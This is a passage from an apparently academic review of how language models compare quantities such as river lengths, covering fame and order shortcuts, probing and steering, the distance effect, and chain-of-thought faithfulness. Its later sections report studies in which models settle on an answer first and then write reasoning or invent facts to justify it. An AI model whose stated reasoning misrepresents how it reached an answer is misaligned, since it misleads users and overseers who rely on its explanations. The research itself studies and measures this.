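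The experiment does suggest an indirect way fame could influence a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made later attention heads attend less to the name, including the heads that retrieve facts about it. A model asked which of two rivers is longer might therefore retrieve less information about the length of an obscure one and rely more on other cues. This would fit the explanation of Lehmann and colleagues' results in which a model always adds up the same kinds of evidence and imprecise knowledge contributes little. Ferrando and colleagues did not test comparative questions.

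Exposure also has more gradual effects inside the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measures how well a linear formula imitates OLMo-7B's step from one term to another, such as from "John Lennon" to "The Beatles", and uses these measures to predict how often the terms occur in the model's training text. The measures contained information about frequency that the model's probabilities did not. If the hidden states of frequently mentioned entities are more orderly, a probe for length may work best on famous rivers. Heinzerling and Inui sampled only from the top tenth of entities by Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length, so the attribute directions they found might then be less clear for obscure entities.

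### Separating fame from the attribute

A direction fitted to length can include fame even if the model represents the two separately. Suppose that part of a river's hidden state is

$$h = L\,a + F\,b$$

where $L$ is its length and $F$ its fame, both scaled to the same spread, and $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions of equal size. The first component in partial least squares is the direction that varies most closely with length. If length and fame have correlation $r$, that direction is

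$$v \propto \text{Cov}(h, L) = a + r\,b$$

A push along $v$ therefore raises the river's fame as well as its length. The pairs that Lehmann and colleagues used imply a correlation of about 0.34 between fame and length for rivers, which would put 0.32 of the push along the fame direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random push of the same size would typically put only about 0.016 there. A model that chose by fame alone would change its answers far more often for pushes along $v$ than for random ones, and so would pass the test that El-Shangiti and colleagues used.

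Discarding wrong answers can make the problem worse. If a model always says that the more famous person is older, discarding its wrong answers leaves exactly the pairs in which that is true. Even if fame and age are unrelated in the full sample, they will have a correlation of about 0.32 among the people in the remaining pairs, assuming both follow bell curves.

Fame alone could not plausibly predict birth year with an $R^2$ of 0.8, because its correlation with birth year would have to be about 0.89. The direction must also contain a good deal of other information about age, but the information about fame could still be what changes the answers.

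A researcher could also fit a direction to fame to separate the two. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (2020) provides a suitable design, in which a probe predicts how many Wikipedia links point to an entity, or which of two entities has more. For OLMo 3, Mozafari and colleagues' mention counts would measure exposure more directly than links do.

Fitting fame separately creates the same problem in reverse, because the fame direction will contain some length. In the simple case above, with $p = a + r\,b$ for the direction fitted to length and $q = b + r\,a$ for the one fitted to fame, the pure length direction is

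$$a = \frac{p - r\,q}{1 - r^2}$$

Pushing along $a$ should then change a model's answers about which river is longer, but not about which is better known. Pushing along the corresponding direction for fame should change its answers about which river is better known, and should affect its answers about length only if the model uses fame to judge length.

The models that Chan and colleagues trained on comparisons of countries' areas would be a good test of the method. Early in training, their choices depended on how often the countries were mentioned. Later, if the training text included enough comparisons, their choices depended on true area. Pushing along the fame direction should therefore change the answers of the early versions, and pushing along the area direction should change those of the later ones.

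## Does better accuracy on wider gaps show that magnitudes are compared?

Interventions need access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell models rarely give to outsiders, but an older test needs only the model's answers. A model that compares lengths should do better on the Rhine and the Irtysh, which is more than three times as long, than on the Irtysh and the Lena, which are almost equally long. Psychologists call this pattern the symbolic distance effect, in which comparisons between named or written items become faster or more accurate as the gap between their values grows.

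### The effect in people

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, showed people two digits and timed how long they took to pick the larger. People took longer when the digits were closer in value. This is surprising, because adults know that 3 is more than 2 as surely as they know that 8 is. People also do worse when the numbers are larger but the gap is the same. The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* gives the example of 7 and 9, on which people do worse than on 2 and 4.

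People pick the larger digit faster from 2 and 8 than from 2 and 3. The explanation that caught on is that they turn each digit into something like a perceived magnitude, then compare the two magnitudes as they would compare two lines. Moyer and Landauer considered two explanations that don't involve an inner scale. People might have memorized every pair of digits with its inequality sign, but that gives no reason for wider gaps to be quicker. Or they might count from one digit to the other, but that should make wider gaps slower.

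Dehaene (2007) gives this idea a mathematical form. Each number corresponds to a bell-shaped spread of activity around a point on an internal continuum, so the spreads for close numbers overlap and people sometimes confuse them. If the points follow the logarithms of the numbers, the model also explains the effect of size. The natural logarithms of 2 and 4 differ by 0.69, while those of 7 and 9 differ by only 0.25.

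### Deriving the effect

Suppose a model has an estimate of each river's length. Measure lengths (or their logarithms) in standard deviations, so that a gap of $D = 1$ is one standard deviation of the attribute across all rivers. Each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. If river A is longer than river B by $D$, the difference between the two estimates is

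$$D + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)$$

The two errors together have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The model is right when the total is positive, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With $s = 1$, accuracy is 64 per cent for a gap of 0.5 and 92 per cent for a gap of 2.

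The distance effect comes entirely from errors, so a flat accuracy curve is not evidence against genuine comparison. With $s = 0.1$, accuracy is already above 99.9 per cent at a gap of 0.5, so a model with good estimates shows almost no distance effect. The effect also depends on the kind of error. A model that recalls both lengths exactly for 80 per cent of pairs and guesses on the rest scores 90 per cent at every gap.

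### How fame produces the same curve

Now take a model that has no information about length and always picks the better-known river. Let fame have a correlation of $r$ with length, and scale both to a standard deviation of 1. A river's fame is then

$$f = r\,v + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

where $v$ is its length and $e$ is everything else that makes a river famous. If A is longer than B by $D$, their difference in fame is

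$$f_A - f_B = r D + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,(e_A - e_B)$$

The model is right when this is positive. Since $e_A - e_B$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r D}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

With $r = 0.6$, accuracy is 60 per cent for a gap of 0.5 and 86 per cent for a gap of 2. The longer river is more likely to be better known when the difference in length is large, so choosing by fame works better on wide gaps.

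The two formulas have the same form, so a model that chooses by fame is as accurate at each gap as one that compares lengths with an error of $s = \sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is 1.33 when $r = 0.6$. A researcher can't distinguish these two models by plotting accuracy against the gap, however many pairs they test. The same derivation works for any other cue that correlates with length, including the word-association score.

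A model can also produce the curve without comparing the two rivers, by using the length of only one. Suppose it has the exact length of the second river, ignores the first, and names the second whenever it is longer than the overall average. For two rivers drawn at random from a bell curve, the mean of their lengths is independent of the difference between them. When the second river is the longer one, its length is that mean plus $D/2$, and the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2}$. The second river is therefore above the overall average with probability $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$. When it is the shorter one, it is below the overall average with the same probability. The model's accuracy therefore follows the same formula as genuine comparison with $s = 1$.

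### Conflict pairs and pairs of equal fame

Sorting the pairs by fame tells the explanations apart. A model that chooses by fame alone gets every conflict pair wrong and every other pair right, whatever the gap. Its overall accuracy rises with the gap only because conflict pairs become rarer. The table shows accuracy at gaps of 0.5 and 2 for three invented models. The third compares lengths with an error of $s = 1$ but adds 0.7 to the total in favour of the better-known river.

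| Model | Longer river better known | Conflict pairs | Equally known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by fame | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 50% |
| Compares lengths | 64% → 92% | 64% → 92% | 64% → 92% |
| Compares lengths, favours fame | 80% → 97% | 44% → 82% | 64% → 92% |

Real models wouldn't follow fame so rigidly. If a model has only a noisy signal of how famous each river is, its accuracy on conflict pairs will rise with the gap in length, because conflict pairs with a large gap tend to be nearly equal in fame. But that accuracy can only rise towards 50 per cent. If it goes higher and keeps rising, the model must be using something other than fame.

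Pairs of equal fame give a cleaner test in principle, but they depend on a good measure of fame. Suppose researchers match rivers on page views while the model relies on exposure, and the two correlate at 0.76, as Mozafari and colleagues found for OLMo 3. Suppose also that exposure correlates with length at 0.6, and that page views correlate with length only through exposure. A model that always picks the river with more exposure would then still be right on 58 per cent of matched pairs at a gap of 0.5 and 78 per cent at a gap of 2. Matching on page views would reduce the false distance effect but not remove it.

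Neither method detects a model that uses the length of only one river. To detect one, a researcher can choose pairs in which both rivers are longer than average, or both shorter, and test each pair in both orders. A model that uses only the second river's length will pick the same position, first or second, in both orders, so it will score 50 per cent at any gap.

If a model answers from remembered sentences, its accuracy should follow a different curve. Writers tend to compare items that are close in rank, so memory should help most on narrow gaps. If the training text compared pairs regardless of the gap, accuracy would be the same at every distance. For example, a model that remembers 60 per cent of narrow pairs and 10 per cent of wide ones, and guesses on the rest, scores 80 per cent on the narrow pairs and 55 per cent on the wide ones. If it chooses by fame instead of guessing, accuracy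 may dip in the middle, where the gap is too wide for memory to help much and too narrow for fame to help much.

### Early tests on language models

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in GPT-3, a long-obsolete OpenAI model. A language model's response time depends on the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of the question, so they instead measured confidence as the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

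The researchers asked whether one animal is bigger or smaller than another, using 240 questions per pair that covered both orders and many small changes of format. One set of animals had three-letter names (ant, bat, owl, cat, pig and cow), and another had five-letter names (snail, raven, koala, camel and whale). Within each of these sets, the researchers chose names that occur about equally often, so that familiarity would not explain the result. A third set, from ant to whale, came from people's ratings of size. Confidence rose with the difference in size in all three sets.

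This is a real and early attempt to rule out exposure, but it doesn't rule out word association. "Ant" probably appears near "tiny" and "whale" near "huge", however common each word is overall. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the test for the third set treats 5,040 answers as separate observations when they come from only 21 pairs of animals. Only one of those pairs, the ant and the whale, has the widest gap.

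Results in other domains were mixed. GPT-3 was too confident about plain numbers for any effect to show, so the researchers gave it two variables, such as x is two and y is five, and asked which was greater. Confidence then rose with the gap, and it also rose when they added "hundred" to both numbers. A logarithmic scale can't explain the second increase, because 200 and 300 are as far apart on it as 2 and 3. Letters of the alphabet showed no distance effect, and months showed the reverse, with GPT-3 more confident about consecutive months than distant ones. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the effect appears for size but not for order. Remembered text is a plausible explanation for the months result, since people often write months in sequence.

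Other early work looked for the distance effect in how models represent numbers. According to Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Shah and colleagues (2023) found it in the embeddings a model assigns to number tokens before taking context into account. Shah and colleagues used the similarity of two embeddings in place of reaction time, assuming that similar embeddings are harder to tell apart. They also found the size effect and an effect of the ratio between the numbers.

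Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on numbers inside sentences, using four models, including BERT and Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity between two numbers fell almost perfectly with the distance between them. The size effect was less regular in Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training on mathematics. There it appeared in sentences about one number being greater than another, but not in sentences about one being smaller. Neither study's measure involves a choice between two numbers. Neighbouring numbers could have similar embeddings just because they occur in similar sentences, and the model might not use that similarity when it compares them.

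When numbers are written as digits, a distance effect may also partly reflect how similar the strings of digits are. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that models' judgments of how similar two numbers are reflect both their distance on a roughly logarithmic scale and how many characters must change to turn one into the other. By the second measure, 199 is further from 200 than 900 is. String similarity is less of a problem for river names such as "Rhine" and "Irtysh", unless the model recalls the rivers' lengths as digits.

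### Opposite effects for familiar and new orders

Russin and colleagues carried out the most extensive test, with people, small networks and language models. They start from two ways of working out a transitive inference, and define distance as the number of places between two items in the order. If the learner already has a rank for each item, it can compare the two ranks in one step, and accuracy should rise with distance. They model this comparison with the formula for noisy estimates, using a single term for the noise in the difference. If the learner is given only a list of relations, it has to follow them from one item to the other, and accuracy should fall with distance because a longer chain gives more chances to fail.

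Forty people learned an order of seven pictures by choosing between neighbouring pictures and getting feedback. In one test, they compared any two of the seven with no clues. In the other, they saw new pictures together with all the relations they needed.

| Measure | Learned pictures | New pictures with relations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, distance one | 74% | 94% |
| Accuracy, distance six | 92% | 70% |
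| Response time | No clear change with distance | About 5 seconds, rising to 15 |

The accuracies are the fitted statistical model's estimates for a typical participant. Only 22 of the 40 individuals showed both predicted trends in accuracy. Response times for the learned pictures also did not clearly change, which is a slight problem because Moyer and Landauer discovered the effect in response times.

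The ten small transformers showed the same two opposite trends in accuracy. The reverse effect is less impressive here because the researchers trained these networks to write out chains of relations before answering. When they trained other networks to write out each inferred relation instead of copying the given ones, the most distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than the closer ones. So the reverse effect depends on the method of reasoning.

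Both the people and the small networks were more accurate on the neighbouring pairs they had trained on than on pairs two places apart, and their accuracy rose again at wider gaps. A mixture of remembering the trained pairs and comparing positions on a scale would produce this dip.

### What the counts refer to

Russin and colleagues then tested 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The familiar attributes were country population, US state population, city population, country area and the body mass of animals. Each list had 11 items, but the analysis used only the middle seven. The prompt asked whether a statement ranking one item above another was true or false. Each pair appeared once as a true statement and once as a false one, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. For new relations, the prompt listed ten facts about the heights of people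 with common first names, or about the populations of invented cities. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

The main text and the appendix count the results differently.

| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 15 of 18 models | Accuracy trends upwards for familiar items and downwards for new relations |
| 82 of 110 combinations of model and attribute | Accuracy on familiar items is higher at distance six than at distance one |
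| 15 of 22 models | Accuracy on new relations is lower at distance six than at distance one |

The count of 15 out of 18 models uses the slope across all distances, averaged over the five familiar attributes and the two kinds of new relation. It leaves out four models whose answers about familiar items were no better than chance: the two smallest Llama models, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-1.7B. This is reasonable because a model with no usable knowledge of the items can't show the distance effect that either account predicts. The other two counts include all 22 models and compare only the two extreme distances. The number 15 appears in both counts by coincidence, and it needn't refer to the same models.

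The 82 of 110 is about 75 per cent, which is solid but not overwhelming, and each of the 110 results is very noisy. Only one pair among seven items is six places apart, so accuracy at that distance is based on just four answers for attributes with two lists, and two answers for cities, which had one list. The slopes are the better measure because they use more of the data.

The reverse effect for new relations contradicts some earlier studies, mentioned by Russin and colleagues, that found the ordinary distance effect when the prompt listed the relations. End items may explain the disagreement. Some models in Russin and colleagues' own tests did better on pairs near either end of the list, and pairs that are far apart are more likely to include an end item. The researchers left out the outer items for this reason.

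### Was fame controlled?

For the familiar items, the researchers excluded names with more than one meaning, as well as countries and cities with few Wikipedia page views. This removes the most obscure entities but doesn't make the rest equally well known. They also used a pilot on Qwen3-32B to choose the spacing of the items, so that this model would be near chance on neighbours and near perfect at distance six. The distance effect in Qwen3-32B, the source of most of their examples, therefore partly results from how they chose the items.

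Fame could explain some of the effect. Countries six places apart in population differ by a factor of about 18. If the natural logarithms of country populations have a standard deviation of 2, and fame has a correlation of 0.54 with population (the figure implied by Lehmann and colleagues' pairs), a model that chose by fame alone would be right on about 54 per cent of neighbouring pairs and 74 per cent of pairs six places apart. That difference is enough to count as a distance effect in the tallies above, but 74 per cent is well short of near-perfect accuracy.

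The lists suggest that fame is a better guide to some attributes than to others. The middle seven US states run from Oklahoma and Alabama up to New York and Florida, so fame would be a good guide there. But the smallest of the seven countries by area is Japan, which is surely better known to English readers than Mongolia or Algeria. The smallest of the seven cities is Chicago, and the list also includes Chennai and Kolkata. Pairs such as Japan and Mongolia, or Chicago and Chennai, are conflict pairs. The researchers have published their code, so anyone could rerun the models and check whether accuracy on these pairs passes 50 per cent and rises with the gap.

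A model could also do better on wider gaps while using only one of the two items. Suppose it answers "true" whenever the first item is above the middle of the seven, "false" when it is below, and guesses when it is the middle item. It would score 58 per cent at distance one, 88 per cent at distance three and 100 per cent at distance six. Presenting each pair in both orders does not prevent this, because the model's answers depend on which item comes first.

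### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If a model has a stored order, that order should interfere with its use of false statements in the prompt. Russin and colleagues gave people eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. For 49 people the statements matched reality, and accuracy rose with distance. For another 50 the researchers shuffled the order, and accuracy fell with distance. The median response time was 1.9 seconds in the first group and 10.3 seconds in the second. With shuffled statements, people correctly answered 56 to 61 per cent of the non-neighbouring pairs where the statements contradicted reality, and 83 to 87 per cent where the statements agreed with it.

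The language models showed a similar conflict. They were told to rely only on the comparisons in the prompt, but in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and attribute, they were less accurate when those comparisons reversed the real order than when they followed it. The better a model did on a set of items without any context, the worse it tended to do when the prompt reversed their order.

In 89 of 110 combinations, accuracy on the reversed orders was at least 10 percentage points higher when models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning than when they answered directly. In one failed attempt, Qwen2.5-32B connected two chains of relations by adding that Texas has more people than Kansas, which is true but was not in the prompt.

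These conflicts show that a stored order influences the answers, but the cities could just as easily be ordered by fame as by population. A researcher could test this with two sets of false relations, one that contradicts the population order but agrees with the fame order, and one that does the opposite. The set that lowers accuracy more would indicate which order the model has stored.

Other experiments with small networks suggest when a network learns to store an order. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks learned the ranks and answered directly. When all the orders were about equally common, they learned to follow the relations in the prompt. At intermediate settings they could do both. The order of countries by population hardly changes from one text to the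 next, so a model should learn to store it.

### Erasing the rank direction

To test whether stored ranks cause the distance effect, Russin and colleagues looked for a rank direction, an attribute direction for items' places in the familiar order. They then erased it at every layer, wherever an item's name appeared. Separately, they disabled the attention heads that attended most to the relevant relations in the prompt while the model reasoned, replacing each head's output with its average.

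| Intervention | Familiar items, direct answers | Relations in the prompt, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Disable heads that read the prompt | Little change | Accuracy falls |

This pattern appeared both in small networks with two of 32 heads disabled and in Qwen3-32B with 32 of 4,096 disabled. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads in Qwen3-32B had little effect. For US states, erasing the rank direction also largely removed the distance effect. This is good evidence that the model answers the two kinds of question differently, and that its direct answers depend on information related to rank.

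In the small networks, inverting the direction so that large and small states swapped positions pushed accuracy below chance and reversed the distance effect, as expected if the answer comes directly from an item's position. In Qwen3-32B, the inversion had neither effect. Writing an unrelated order along the direction also shifted the direct answers only slightly towards that order. The rank direction may be one of several sources that the model uses, or later layers may not process an edited position in the normal way.

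Erasure can't distinguish rank from fame, any more than a push along a fitted direction can. The method, least-squares concept erasure, changes the hidden states $h$ so that

$$\text{Cov}(h', z) = 0$$

where $h'$ is the edited hidden state and $z$ is the item's rank. Any quantity that a later layer reads from $h'$ by a linear formula then has no correlation with rank across the items used to fit the direction. That includes fame. Suppose a model chooses states by fame alone. After the edit, what remains of its fame signal no longer agrees with population more often than not, so its accuracy falls to about chance and its distance effect disappears. A model that compares populations would show the same results. A better test would first separate the rank direction from fame.

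### How steep the curve is

A rise in accuracy with distance is weak evidence of genuine comparison, because fame, word association and the value of a single item can all produce it. It does count against the explanation that a model relies only on order of mention, or only on remembered sentences about close pairs. Some of the same doubts apply to Lehmann and colleagues' finding that larger models follow their own numbers more when those numbers are far apart.

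How quickly accuracy rises is more informative, because each shortcut limits how accurate a model can be at a given gap. At a gap of one standard deviation, a model that uses only one river's length is right at most 76 per cent of the time, and a model that uses only fame is right 70 per cent of the time if fame and length have a correlation of 0.6. That correlation would have to be 0.92 for the model using fame to reach 95 per cent at the same gap. The strongest positive correlation implied by Lehmann and colleagues' pairs was 0.54. A combination of cues could do better, so a researcher would have to measure how well the best combination predicts the true lengths and calculate the maximum accuracy from that.

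Close pairs may then be the most informative. At a gap of half a standard deviation, choosing the more famous river gives only 60 per cent accuracy if fame has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and judging from one river's length alone gives 64 per cent. Even the rough cues that models use for mixed units fail mostly near ties. A model that is right on 95 per cent of close pairs shows a smaller distance effect than a less accurate model, but its accuracy is stronger evidence that it compares the two lengths. The two rivers should be on different continents, so that the model is less likely to remember a sentence comparing them.

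## Does written-out reasoning remove the shortcuts?

A model that has to name the longer of two rivers immediately must find both lengths and compare them inside its layers. If it can write first, it can write that the Rhine is 1,230 km long and the Irtysh is 4,248 km long, and those figures become part of the text it uses to choose. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and most current models produce one before they answer.

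Writing out the values could replace a shortcut with a genuine comparison because it splits a hard task into two easier ones, recalling each value and then comparing them. Models can state many values when asked for them one at a time, and the models that Yuchi and colleagues tested made no errors when comparing numbers written in the same notation. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, writing down the two subjects first raised accuracy from near chance to near perfect.

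But when the model writes each figure, its hidden states already contain the question and any lean towards one of the names. Suppose fame makes "Rhine" the likelier answer before the model writes anything. That lean could also make a low figure for the Irtysh more probable, say 900 km. The model would then correctly compare the Rhine's 1,230 km with 900 km and answer "Rhine", but fame would have influenced the answer through the written figure. Or the model might write both lengths correctly and name the Rhine anyway. A researcher therefore has to find out both whether a lean affects the figures and whether the figures affect the answer.

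A model that settles on an answer early may still have made a genuine comparison. It could favour the Irtysh because of the river's position on an internal scale of length, then write figures that agree. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning a model generates after the conclusion is established, and points out that it can still be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

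### Qwen3 with reasoning turned on

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparative questions on the three Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on, allowing up to 1,024 new tokens per reply. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount.

In the balanced subset, written-out reasoning also made the effects of order, fame and word association negligible in the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, fame and word association mattered about as much as before, and order mattered less but still had a strong effect. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning can remove these three shortcuts, but it comes from a single family of models.

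Lehmann and colleagues expected reasoning to push internal consistency close to 100 per cent, but it did not. This shortfall is less damning than it sounds, because they compared each answer with figures the model had given in separate prompts, without reasoning. If the figures a model wrote while reasoning ranked 15 per cent of pairs differently from those earlier figures, the model would score only 85 per cent even if its answers always followed its reasoning. The study's three example replies illustrate this mismatch.

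| Question | Separate figures | Figures in the reasoning | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mountain is lower, Mount Davis or Grand Colombier? | 2,160 m; 1,686 m | 1,482 m; 1,547 m | 979 m; 1,534 m |
| Which pepper is milder, Dragon's Breath or Trinidad Scorpion Butch T? (millions of heat units) | 1.0; 1.4 | 2.5; 1.4 | 2.48; 1.46 |
| Which river is shorter, the Breg or the Krka? | 120 km; 76 km | 30 km; 70 km | 49 km; 73 km |

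In all three examples, the model's answer was correct and agreed with the figures in its reasoning, but it still counts as inconsistent. Three chosen examples can't show how common this is.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly changes whether a model follows its numbers, not how good the numbers are. The equal rises in accuracy and consistency are evidence against this. For example, a model's answers might be right for 60 per cent of pairs, and the figures it gives separately might be independently right for 80 per cent. The answers and figures would then disagree on 44 per cent of pairs, with the figures right on 32 per cent and the answers right on 12 per cent. If reasoning made the model follow its separate figures in a quarter of these cases, accuracy would rise by 5 points (8 gained and 3 lost), but consistency would rise by 11. The two can rise equally only if overall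 accuracy stays the same on the pairs that the separate figures get wrong. One likely reason it did is that the models often wrote better figures while reasoning, as they did in the examples.

### What the reasoning looks like

Lehmann and colleagues also read a sample of the reasoning by hand. In many cases, the model seemed to choose an answer before giving any numbers, then gave numbers that supported it. Sometimes it used a rule of thumb, skipped the reasoning or ran out of tokens. In the third example, Qwen3-32B wrote that the Krka is a bit longer before it gave either length. It then added that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that longer rivers can have more such features, which is close to stating the fame shortcut explicitly.

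This reading was informal. The researchers do not count the patterns, and they leave a systematic analysis to later work. Their conclusion that the reasoning often reflects rationalization also does not fit well with their measurements. If the larger models' reasoning had only justified answers they would have given anyway, order and fame should have affected those answers as much as they did without the reasoning.

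### Facts and standards that shift

Arcuschin and colleagues studied written reasoning more systematically, though only for pairs of questions on which a model gave contradictory answers. Most often, the model's stated facts changed between the two questions. Asked which of two films was released later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, picked *Taal* over *Puratchikkaaran* in all 25 replies. When the question named the films in reverse order, it picked *Puratchikkaaran* in 23 of 25 replies. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but dated *Puratchikkaaran* earlier or later to fit its answer.

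In other cases, the model changed its argument. Asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and answered no. Asked the reverse, it often answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Among the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, only the facts changed in a median of 52 per cent of those pairs, and only the argument changed in a median of 18 per cent. Another language model sorted the pairs, and agreement on the finer categories was only moderate.

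Some of these contradictions could be random error, because the researchers had only ten replies to each version of a question. A model that guessed at random would favour one particular version by the required 50 points on about 2 per cent of pairs. The researchers therefore collected 100 replies per question for the contradictory pairs from the eight most consistent models. About three quarters of the pairs still met the criteria, whereas random guessing would almost never produce so large a gap in samples of that size. The contradiction rate for GPT-4o-mini also barely changed when they made its sampling more or less random.

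This rules out luck as the main explanation, but the order of the names might still affect which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that recall can't explain the pairs in which only the argument changed. They also find it suspicious that models tend to give the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the reverse, but the way they chose the pairs largely guarantees this. They kept only pairs in which the model was much more accurate on one version, and if the reasoning is coherent in both, the wrong answer must rest on a wrong fact. Better evidence is that answers leaned the same way within whole groups of questions, towards "yes" or "no", and that a probe could partly predict this lean before the reasoning began. The researchers didn't shift the hidden states along the probe's direction, so they haven't shown that this early signal causes the answers.

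Models seem to invent facts most readily when they don't know them. Without extended thinking, Claude said it had no release date for *Puratchikkaaran*. With extended thinking, it gave dates as far apart as 1987 and 2008, so a bias toward one answer could easily have determined which date it gave. More reasoning can make this worse. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to settle on an answer at least once in ten replies for 27 per cent of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5 per cent, and contradictions became slightly more common. The researchers found that the longer reasoning sometimes ended in made-up reasons for an answer.

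### Changing what the model has written

A researcher has to change the written values to find out whether they decide the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) replaced entire chains of reasoning in five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was spotting anachronisms, which, like comparing ages, often depends on dates. A probe predicted the final answers on this task almost perfectly from the hidden state just before the reasoning.

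When their reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20 per cent of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when it was replaced with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms. A model may therefore not need its reasoning to reach an answer, yet still follow that reasoning when it is wrong.

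Cox and colleagues also pushed the hidden states towards the wrong answer. The models sometimes invented facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times they gave true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. They had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success changing reasoning models' decisions about whether to use a tool. Their pushes reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

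*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds small random offsets to quantities in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Small offsets would be misleading for comparative questions, because changing the Irtysh from 4,248 km to 4,260 km shouldn't affect the choice. A test on rivers would need one change that reverses the order, such as 848 km for the Irtysh, and another that doesn't, such as 3,848 km. A model that relies on the written lengths should switch to "Rhine" only after the first change. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a suitable method for reasoning models, which inserts text into the model's own reasoning and leaves the question unchanged, so that any change in the answer comes from the insertion.

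Such a test should include pairs that the model originally got wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, changed one value in arithmetic problems, in the task and not in the model's reasoning, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Counting only the problems that GLM-5.3, a recent open model, had originally solved raised its measured rate by 7.4 percentage points. The general formula for the difference is

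$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer changes correctly after the edit, and $C$ is 1 if the original answer was correct. For rivers, suppose a model uses written lengths on half of the pairs. On those it is right 95 per cent of the time and responds correctly to 90 per cent of the edits. On the rest it guesses, and responds correctly to 10 per cent. The true rate is 50 per cent, but among originally correct answers it is 62 per cent.

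Even if a model always answered according to altered lengths, that would not show where its own figures come from. A researcher would also have to change the model's initial lean toward one answer, for instance by reversing the order of the names or altering the hidden states before the reasoning starts, and see whether the model writes different lengths.

### Reasoning that helps without saying anything

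Reasoning can improve answers even when its content is empty. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions about single entities and replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Question set | No reasoning | Filler | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

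On a single attempt, filler provided most of the gain, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the extra tokens giving the model room for more computation. Content helped too, since a list of facts from the model's earlier reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed, worked better than filler of similar length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly 41 per cent of the time when its reasoning contained only correct facts, and 26 per cent when it contained at least one false fact. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when they compared replies to the same question.

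Part of Qwen3's improvement on comparative questions may therefore have come from extra computation rather than from the lengths it wrote. Running the same questions with filler would separate the two effects. If order and fame also lost their influence with filler, the written lengths would not explain why the shortcuts disappeared.

### Direct answers and reasoned answers

Most of what researchers know about fame, order and attribute directions in comparative questions comes from models that answered directly, and it may not apply to models that write out their reasoning. When Russin and colleagues erased a rank direction, direct answers got worse but reasoned ones hardly did. But the reasoned answers were about relations in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the rank direction matters when a model reasons about familiar items. It might still affect those answers by changing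 the values the model writes, so anyone who intervenes on a reasoning model should record those values as well as the final answer.

Results from recent models that reason before answering are encouraging but indirect evidence that reasoning removes the shortcuts. GPT-5 ordered events without error when it reasoned enough. The reasoning models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested rarely contradicted themselves, though they could still have relied consistently on fame. The study excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't publish those models' reasoning.

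Reasoning probably helps least on easy pairs, where a direct answer is usually right. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models' initial belief was strong, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Reasoning can help more on close pairs if the model knows both values well enough to write them down. When the model has to guess a value, the guess may depend on fame or on the order of the names, and comparing the written numbers correctly won't remove that influence.

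## Which combination of tests tells the accounts apart?

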